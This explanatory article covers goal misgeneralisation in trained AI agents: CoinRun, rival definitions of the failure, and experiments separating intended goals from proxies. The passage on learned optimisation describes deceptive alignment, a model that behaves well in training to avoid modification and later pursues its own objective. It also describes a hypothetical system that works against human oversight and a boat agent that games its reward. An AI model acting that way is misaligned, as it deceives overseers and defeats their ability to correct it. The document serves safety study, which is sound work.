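# Goal misgeneralisation and whether trained AI systems have goals or urges

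## How training shapes what an agent is disposed to do

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine-learning system in an unfamiliar situation keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them for something its designers did not intend. This happens even though the feedback they gave it in training was correct. The standard example is a game-playing program that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When researchers moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end of the level.

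People have discussed the problem publicly since at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it in deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by reward, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier version of their paper used the phrase "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the present name, which has since entered general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways AI models can come to conflict with their developers' intentions.

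The term "goal misgeneralisation" implies that the agent has a goal, which is disputable. Training might instead give the agent something closer to an urge, which certain cues trigger and which favours certain actions. Goals and urges are both dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever their cause. This section therefore starts with how training produces dispositions of any kind.

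### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's primer, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that rates the current state. The rewards from one attempt at the task, or episode, add up to the return. The agent's policy maps its observations to actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine how it responds. Training adjusts these parameters to increase the expected return.

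CoinRun, the game in the coin example, has all these parts. It is an arcade-style game in which software generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It used only the current screen image, with no memory of earlier frames.

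A single reward at the end of a level somehow has to change a jump that the agent made many steps before. Policy-gradient methods do this in a way that OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same primer, derives step by step. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the training program records each situation, the action taken there and the rewards. For each recorded action, the program then works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more likely in that situation. It multiplies this change by a weight that reflects how much reward the action led to, averages over the batch, and moves the parameters a short way in the resulting direction. In symbols, the direction is

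∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Φₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s at time t, and Φₜ for the weight. In the simplest version Φ is the return of the whole episode. That credits an action with rewards that arrived before the agent took it, which on average cancel out and only add noise, so the usual practice is to count only what comes afterwards.

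Even then the weight is a crude guide, because in an easy level almost any action leads to the coin. To correct for this, the training algorithm subtracts an estimate of the return that the agent could expect from that situation anyway. The result is an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it does than the policy's average. In many systems a second network, called the critic, estimates the expected return, while the actor chooses the actions. If the critic's estimate in front of a hole is 6, and the agent jumps, reaches the coin and gets a return of 10, the advantage is 4 and the update makes a jump more likely in front of that hole. If the agent had fallen in and got nothing, the advantage would have been −6 and the update would have made the jump less likely. The critic learns at the same time, by narrowing the gap between its estimates and the actual returns.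 The CoinRun agent learned by a close relative of this method, with an actor and a critic that shared the layers for processing the image.

An update of this kind changes which actions the agent tends to take in which situations. Reward enters the formula as a multiplier during training, but the coin does not appear there as a thing to seek, and the CoinRun actor never receives reward as an input. Because the same parameters are used in every situation, strengthening a jump in front of one hole also changes what the agent does in front of other holes, and perhaps in front of other things that the network processes in a similar way. The result is a disposition, but the formula does not specify the mechanism that produces it. A network could represent an outcome and steer towards it, or it could link certain sights to certain moves. If both mechanisms produce the same actions in training, they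 earn the same reward.

### When training leaves the answer open

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. This means the agent meets kinds of situations, or a mixture of them, that it did not meet in training. Langosco and colleagues produced such a shift by changing only the coin's position. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test levels it was placed at random within the agent's reach.

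The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as before. It still got the coin sometimes, because the coin often lay in its path. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only cycled through rightward moves. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. This seems right, since the agent also ran past coins in plain view.

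Reaching the coin was the intended goal, the outcome the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Reaching the right-hand end was a proxy, meaning a feature or outcome that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not accompany it later. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end, an agent heading for either would make the same moves and collect the same 10 points.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training in general terms as selecting one function from a large family according to its score on the training data. Two settings of the parameters can score equally well on that data and still behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and also on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network design and training method to favour some solutions over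 others. For CoinRun, the family includes policies that go to the coin, go to the end of the level, head for a tall wall, or simply move right whenever they can, and all of them earn the same reward on every training level.

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons to expect that agents will often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. The proxy may rest on features that are simpler or that suit the network better. It may also be denser, so the agent gets evidence of progress more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. They argue that the failure can occur only if the training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills and some proxy exists that diverges from the intended goal in the new environment. Almost any realistic task would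 meet both conditions, though they are not sufficient for the failure to occur.

The training reward does not fully determine what an agent will do outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a pattern in what agents do there. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and another 96 had a second stage, most of them with a different object. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, repeating this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had encountered before.

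Although training had given these agents no guidance on how to choose between two such objects, their choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young assigned each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting. The agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour. After the second stage of training, they were still attracted to features of the first object, even where the second object lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents became much less responsive to the second object's new features. An agent's behaviour in a new maze therefore depends on the order in which it learned things as well as on the reward it last trained for.

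Brown and Young measured which object an agent reached first, though they describe the results in terms of the agents' "values" and "preferences". The measurements are good evidence of stable dispositions, but they do not show whether an agent represented the red cross as an outcome to bring about or was just drawn towards crosses, since either would produce orderly scores.

### Telling the failure from its neighbours

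Agents also do unwanted things because the reward itself was wrong, which is called specification gaming. Google DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that controlled a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, and added a reward for hitting green blocks on the course to help it do so. The best policy under that reward was to go round in circles hitting the same blocks again and again, and the agent did this. Langosco and colleagues use the agent's score to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. An agent that exploits a badly written reward scores high on it, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores low on a correct reward in the new environment.

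An agent may score low simply because it has lost its competence. Shah and colleagues show both this failure and goal misgeneralisation in one environment, a three-dimensional world full of obstacles where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the correct order. The order changes between episodes. The agent gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a second bot, the "expert", visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

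When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards and so gave it evidence that something had gone wrong. It scored well below the 0 or 1 that an agent standing still or moving at random would usually have got, because it was still competent enough to follow the anti-expert.

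CoinRun is the same kind of case as the anti-expert. The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for nothing else. The agent could still run, jump and dodge. It is fair to blame the training levels, which always put the coin at the end, but this explains how the disposition arose, not what it is.

### Wanting the end, or an urge to move right

The CoinRun agent may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it may only have had an urge to move right. Roughly, a goal is a representation of an outcome that guides the agent's action, and achieving that outcome would end the action. An urge is a response to a cue that favours a type of action without representing an outcome. In an ordinary test level, either would take the agent along the same path, past the coin and up to the wall.

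In other levels, an agent with the goal of reaching the end would behave differently from one with an urge to run right. If the end lay to the left of the starting point, the agent with the goal should turn left, provided that it could recognise the end, while the agent with the urge should still run right. If the end wall had a gap in it, the agent with the goal should stop there or come back, and the agent with the urge should run through. A level in which the agent had to take a few steps back before it could go forward would also distinguish them. These tests are all imperfect, because each introduces a further distribution shift. An agent that fails to turn left may never have learned to run in that direction, in which case the failure is better evidence about its competence than about its motivation.

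Whether we describe a system as having a goal or an urge also affects how much danger we should expect from it. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine a future system that pursues an undesired goal and knows its designers would penalise it for showing this. It would behave perfectly in training and work against human oversight later. To do this, the system would have to keep pursuing the same outcome and find new ways to reach it in unfamiliar circumstances. An urge to move right doesn't involve either ability. A capable agent with a dangerous urge would still be a serious problem, but one would expect the damage to occur where the urge's cue appears and to take the form the urge favours.

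Repairs would also differ. If a wrong goal drives the behaviour, engineers would need to change the outcome that the agent represents, and a successful change should alter its behaviour in every setting where that goal was at work, whatever route the agent took to it. An urge has no represented outcome to correct, so engineers would have to weaken the link between the cue and the action or train a stronger competing response, and a fix for one cue may not work for the next. Someone who mistook the CoinRun agent's urge for a goal might make the end of the level worthless to it, but the agent would still run right.

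## Three definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Short definitions of goal misgeneralisation assume that the system has a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes an AI system that learns a goal which seems correct in training but proves wrong in use. It is unclear whether this definition covers an agent with only an urge to run to the right.

Three more careful definitions differ in what they mean by "goal". The strictest requires an objective inside the network. Another requires that a goal explain the agent's behaviour better than fixed reactions do. The loosest requires only that the behaviour fit some task other than the intended one. The same agent can therefore show goal misgeneralisation under one definition but not another.

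### An objective inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described the failure before it had its present name. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings for ones that earn more reward. The network it produces may also be an optimiser, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. The objective used in training is the base objective.

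If the network computes the best policy for its own objective, training amounts to

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. Training scores the policy by the base objective O_base, and the mesa-objective O_mesa affects the score only through the behaviour it leads to. A mesa-objective can therefore agree with the base objective on all the training data and differ from it elsewhere, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

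This can happen even if the training data contains enough information to tell the two objectives apart. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses will still behave exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so training cannot favour either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that it is possible for a nearly optimal policy to pursue a proxy if the training levels that would expose it are rare enough.

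Behaviour alone cannot show that a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. An agent with only an urge to move right has no mesa-objective either, so its failure would need another name. The definition may also exclude some agents that have goals, since a network could represent the end of the level and steer towards it without comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. They also say it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimiser, because researchers have limited means of inspecting networks and no precise general definition of an optimiser.

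They do offer an argument about when training would produce one. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do a total amount P of selecting, measured by how many times it halves the set of candidate policies. If it spends all of this on ready-made responses, each kind of situation gets P/N. It could instead spend f(x) of the total on building a search procedure that does an amount x of selecting afresh in every situation, and each would then get

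(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with invented figures, that training has P = 1,000 units of optimisation power, and that it uses f(x) = 400 of them to build a search procedure that adds x = 20 units in each situation. With 10 kinds of situation, ready-made responses alone give 100 units for each kind, compared with 80 if training builds the search procedure. With 100 kinds, ready-made responses alone give 10 units, compared with 26. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and we can't infer much about CoinRun from it. The same few responses to holes and monsters probably work in nearly all CoinRun levels, and the agent had no memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make complex search harder to learn.

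Deceptive alignment is a narrower notion from the same paper. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser has the wrong objective but behaves in the way training rewards to avoid being modified, expecting that it can pursue its own objective later. It needs an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update and some model of what training selects for, whereas an agent can misgeneralise without either.

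### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' definition compares two ways of explaining what an agent does. They wanted a definition that does not depend on inner search, because a mesa-optimiser may search for ways to achieve exactly the intended goal, and a network that does no searching may still competently do the wrong thing.

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between mechanical and goal-based explanation into a calculation. The paper defines a device as a system described directly by its responses to inputs, and an agent as a system described by the function it optimises. The same physical system can be described either way, so Orseau and his colleagues calculate which description accounts better for its behaviour.

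The behaviour comes as a trajectory τ, a record of the situations that the system met and the actions it took. Langosco and colleagues define two mixtures, each of which is a weighted average of the probabilities that many candidate explanations give to this trajectory:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the agent mixture, R is a possible objective, η_agt(R) is its prior weight before the trajectory is observed, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The device mixture likewise has a prior and a likelihood for each fixed policy d. Finding p_dev(τ | d) is straightforward, because one can run the policy and see how often it produces τ. Finding p_agt(τ | R) also requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues R. A common assumption is that the probability of a trajectory is proportional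 to exp(R(τ)), so the agent is more likely to produce trajectories with higher reward but sometimes produces others.

A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it gets a low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for its trajectories there. To find which goal it appears to pursue, one calculates the posterior, the weight of each objective after taking the trajectory into account:

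η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and coloured balloons. It strongly favoured the device mixture when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. It also favoured the device mixture when the triangle followed the walls, because a rule for turning at walls explained the path better than the desire to avoid them that an onlooker might see. It favoured the agent mixture when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. It did so again when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would rarely have got there.

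Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on paths they generated in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy kept taking the shortest route to the place where the goal used to be, and its probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another policy wandered at random until it met the one path it had memorised, and its probability of being an agent was 0.0674. The definition separated a misdirected policy from one that had lost its competence, as they intended.

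However, the test was much easier than CoinRun. The researchers scripted the paths, and the candidate devices could respond only to the kind of square in front of them and to their own last move. A device with so little information could hardly reach a fixed square from a random starting point. None of the policies was a simple urge, such as always going right, that happened to lead to a plausible destination.

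### How the priors change the verdict

Suppose an agent in a grid can move up, down, left or right. In a test level, it makes ten moves to the right, passes a coin that lies just off its path, and arrives at the right-hand end. There are two candidate objectives, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", with a prior of 1/2 each. An agent pursuing the coin would have turned off to get it, so that objective gives the run a probability of practically zero. An agent pursuing the right-hand end might have taken another route or made a mistake, so let that objective give the run a probability of 0.2. The agent mixture is

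p_agt(τ) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.1

and the posterior falls almost entirely on the right-hand end.

A deterministic device is a table that lists one move for each situation. Suppose every such table is equally likely and each of the ten steps presents a new situation. Each entry is then equally likely to be any of the four moves, so the device mixture gives the run a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The agent mixture gives it a probability about 100,000 times larger, and the run is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation.

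Now suppose the device "always go right" has a prior of 1/4. It produces the run with certainty, so the device mixture is about 0.25. This is larger than 0.1, and the probability that the system is an agent drops from almost 1 to 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29. The run no longer counts as goal misgeneralisation, although the system's behaviour is the same. With these numbers, the classification changes once the prior on "always go right" passes about 0.1.

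The result also depends on what the devices can perceive. If every step of the corridor looks the same to them, only one entry in each table matters, and equal weights on all tables already give the run a probability of 1/4. Orseau and colleagues use noisy devices and start by treating every mix of the four moves in a given situation as equally likely. Their formula gives ten identical moves in one repeated situation a probability of about 0.0035, which is far more than one in a million but still less than 0.1.

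The definition doesn't specify the priors. In their grid test, Langosco and colleagues gave every device the same weight, which leaves very little for any particular urge. Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a device whose description takes ℓ bits, as an ideal that ignores how hard the weight is to compute. This would favour simple urges such as "always go right", which have very short descriptions, but many objectives have short descriptions too. Orseau and colleagues give a thermostat as a borderline case, because it can be described about equally briefly as a device that starts heating below a set temperature or as an agent that keeps the room close to that temperature. They also warn that a prior that takes computing time into account may penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent.

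Repeating the same test would not remove this dependence, because evidence can override a prior only if the competing explanations predict different behaviour, and in an ordinary level the goal and the urge predict the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues describe their result as a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already believes, which is reasonable for their purpose. It is a bigger problem for anyone using the definition to find out what training put into the network. A researcher who thinks simple urges are unlikely will find a misgeneralised goal in the same run where a researcher who thinks they are likely will find a device.

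### Behaviour that fits another task

Shah and colleagues define the failure in terms of the tasks a model can do and the tasks it does, without using priors. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little more training. For a toy program that chooses flights using three adjustable weights, they count as capabilities any choices that changing the weights can produce. They call this account of capability provisional.

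A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

- The model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues state explicitly that the model need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue one.

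The capability condition excludes some cases that the agents-and-devices definition would include. Suppose a coin lies on a ledge higher than the agent has learned to jump, and the agent runs on to the end of the level. Its reward is low, and a goal may explain its behaviour well. But if a little retraining could not get it onto the ledge, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. To apply their definition to the ordinary CoinRun agent, one would have to show that a little retraining is enough to make it fetch a displaced coin.

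Their definition applies to any learning system, and they tried it on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Gopher a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluated simple sums. Each sum contained exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values one at a time before giving the answer. The examples served as training data, although Gopher's parameters didn't change.

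The researchers then tested sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there was at least one unknown. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied "6". It asked this even though, according to the prompt, the computer provides the value once all the variables are known.

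This fits the definition well. Gopher could do the arithmetic, since it gave the right answer once it had the user's reply, and one more worked example without unknowns would probably have been enough tuning to stop the needless question. Its behaviour fit the task of asking at least one question and then evaluating the expression, rather than the intended goal of evaluating it with as little interaction as possible.

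It is much less clear that Gopher had this goal. In all ten examples, a question came straight after a new expression, so a new expression may have become a cue for asking one. Gopher adjusted to sums with one unknown or three, so it wasn't only copying the pattern of two questions. This urge to ask might therefore have affected only its first reply, while some better-founded procedure determined when it stopped asking. Shah and colleagues can leave this open because their definition covers both possibilities.

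### Ruling out trivial goals

The condition "some other goal" is too easy to meet, because we can always say that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues noticed this problem with what they call the behavioural objective, the objective a system appears to optimise. Even a brick has one if we allow an objective that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for everything else. If such goals counted, every loss of competence would be goal misgeneralisation. The agent that got stuck when the researchers flipped its view, for example, could be said to have the goal of staying near the top of the map.

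Shah and colleagues block this by requiring that each of their examples include a non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score. Their definition needs this condition but doesn't include it, and they don't spell out what makes a task non-trivial. A sensible reading is that the task can be described without listing the system's own moves, and that a system acting at random or doing nothing would perform badly on it. Staying near the top of the map doesn't count, because something that cannot move could do it. Following the anti-expert around a world full of obstacles does count. Gopher's task counts mainly because it includes arithmetic, since a program that answered every message with a question could do the first half.

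Even with this condition, an urge can qualify as a goal. Getting as far right as possible in CoinRun is a task we can state in advance, and it is non-trivial because a random player would soon fall into a hole. An agent with only an urge to move right and the skill to get past obstacles could score near the optimum. Requiring a non-trivial task therefore rules out empty goals, but it doesn't show that the remaining goals exist inside the agent.

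The agents-and-devices definition relies on its priors to exclude trivial goals. In the ten-move example, there are about a million possible sequences, each with its own objective of the form "make exactly these ten moves in this order". If these objectives share the prior weight equally, the one that matches the observed run gets about a millionth of it, too little to become the favoured explanation. This result depends on the choice of priors, since someone who listed only the matching objective and gave it half the weight would make any behaviour look goal-directed.

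*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a graded alternative. It starts with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and finds the most random policy that reaches each possible level of success. These policies predict what a system pursuing that utility function would do, whether it is skilled or clumsy. The resulting measure reflects roughly how unlikely it is that the system succeeded by accident. This is a better test than low reward plus a plausible story, but a utility function that rewards exactly the actions a system took would still predict them very well, so someone again has to decide beforehand which goals are worth considering.

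### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the definitions to four cases. The first two describe CoinRun agents that behave identically in the test levels but work differently inside.

| Case | Hubinger and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent that searches for a way to the end of the level | Yes | Depends on the priors | Yes, if quick tuning would get it to fetch the coin |
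| CoinRun agent with only an urge to move right | No | Depends on the priors | Yes, on the same condition |
| Agent stuck after researchers flipped its view | No, its skills failed | No, if a device explains its behaviour better | No, if trivial tasks do not count |
| Gopher asking "What's 6?" | Unknown without evidence of inner search | No verdict, since the definition is for reinforcement learning | Yes |

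Only the definition based on inner search distinguishes the two CoinRun agents, and it is the hardest to apply. The other definitions are based on behaviour, so they cannot distinguish agents that behave alike in every test and respond alike to tuning. This makes them practical for finding competent systems that do the wrong thing, but finding such a system does not by itself show that it has a goal.

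## Experiments that separate the intended goal from a proxy

In training, an agent that has learned a proxy behaves like one that has learned the intended goal. Researchers therefore test agents in levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different places, and record where the agents go. The first of these experiments, from 2022, used simple games and small networks, so they tell us little about how often current systems fail. But they let researchers control everything the agents encountered in training and change one thing at a time.

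### Moving the coin in a few levels

CoinRun agents ran past the coin because it had always been at the end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues tested how many exceptions it would take to prevent this. They trained several agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the training levels for each one. They then counted how often each agent reached the end of a test level without the coin. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately, so as not to confuse a loss of skill with a wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and larger shares helped more.

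For comparison, they worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level hit the coin slightly more often than this, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found no such effect. Across ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not. They also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch coins from the whole level.

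The share of such levels needed to remove a proxy will depend on the task, so 2% may not be enough for other tasks.

### Right, or up to the wall

The ordinary test levels don't show whether the CoinRun agent was just moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as the agent's destination, but doesn't show that it had another one.

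They then examined the critic, which estimates future reward. They gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

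The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor moved the agent straight past this point.

In training, moving right usually led to reward, so the updates strengthened it. The wall then stopped the agent and the coin ended the episode, so the actor never needed to learn to stop at the wall by itself. There were no updates during the tests, so a fall in the critic's estimate could not change what the actor did. The critic's lower estimates beyond the wall also may not show that it valued the wall. It had never received images from there in training, so the lower estimates may partly reflect the unfamiliarity of those images.

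Later work gives another reason to expect such mismatches. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation of the input with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. When the representations were separate, the actor's tended to contain information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's specialised in information about value and about how the environment changes. The CoinRun actor and critic shared their image-processing layers, so this finding doesn't explain their disagreement directly. But it suggests that the two parts need different information and may come to depend on different features.

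The mismatch matters because the critic's estimates seem like a convenient way to identify an agent's goal, but in CoinRun they would have indicated the wrong proxy. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralise in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### A corner, a colour and some keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an unreliable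 proxy. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few exceptions made a large difference, which suggests that we can't use the amount of variety needed in one environment to predict the amount needed in another.

Both of these experiments tested a position against an object, while a second maze experiment tested two visual features, colour and shape, against each other. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This figure comes from 102 episodes and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent generalised by colour rather than shape. If the designers had wanted it to reach lines, this would be goal misgeneralisation.

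Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined this result and found a problem with the images. The software shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line. The researchers removed these differences, reduced the mazes to five squares by five, and trained over 1,000 agents in this simpler version.

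The researchers trained the first 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and selects the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The likely explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and which one it comes to rely on is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green grid will respond to a green line much as it did to the yellow one, while an agent that relies on the red grid will miss it.

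To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line. Those that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The channel an agent uses therefore explains much of this variation, but not all of it.

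Changing the random seed also produced some rare oddities. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A researcher who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed it.

In the last of the 2022 experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the proxy was a means to the intended goal. An agent in a maze of keys and chests got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent delayed its rewards by going out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a good strategy when keys were scarce, and it gave the agent more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did.

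Sometimes the agent also spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a similar-looking failure in planning agents. These agents generate states to aim for, and most of them pursue these targets even when they are impossible to reach. Adding a component that learned to reject impossible targets improved the agents' performance. The agent in the key maze had no built-in planner, so its mistake probably had a simpler cause, such as the resemblance between the displayed keys and those in the maze.

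### Distribution shifts that agents cause themselves

In the experiments above, the researchers rearranged the environment between training and testing. Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can also cause the distribution shift itself, just by acting for longer than it did in training.

One experiment uses a small grid containing five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and -1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, then collect apples.

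One group of agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which there were almost always monsters left. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents that had trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields after the monsters were gone only about as often as an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested each of the others on 100 episodes.

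The 25-step agents had enough information to learn the right strategy, because they got rewards for eating apples and never for picking up shields. But a policy of always preferring shields did well enough in 25 steps that training did little to remove it. These agents collected fewer apples and more shields than the 200-step agents, but they didn't ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place them somewhere in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the fully misgeneralised one.

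Another of their agents learned continuously, with no separate test. It got a reward for each tree it chopped down in a grid that could hold ten, and new trees grew faster when more were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. This is a weaker example, because further learning corrected the behaviour and the agent arguably hadn't finished learning the task. But when the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent had no way to recover.

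The agent that followed an "anti-expert" into one penalty after another differs from the previous examples because nobody designed the experiment to produce the failure. The agent came from an earlier project on learning by imitation. During its training, the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres and carry on alone. The agent also had a separate task of predicting where the bot was, but it got no reward for following the bot. Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an expert, an anti-expert and a bot that moved at random, using 100 random seeds for each pairing.

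The prediction task complicates the example slightly because, although the reward was correct, the task also trained the network to keep track of its partner. No bot in training had ever led the agent the wrong way, so following the partner whenever it was present would not have reduced the agent's reward.

Most of the 2022 examples were demonstrations. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of theirs to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. They called for more systematic work, such as counting how many of the features that stay fixed in training cause the failure when changed.

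### Training histories and later choices

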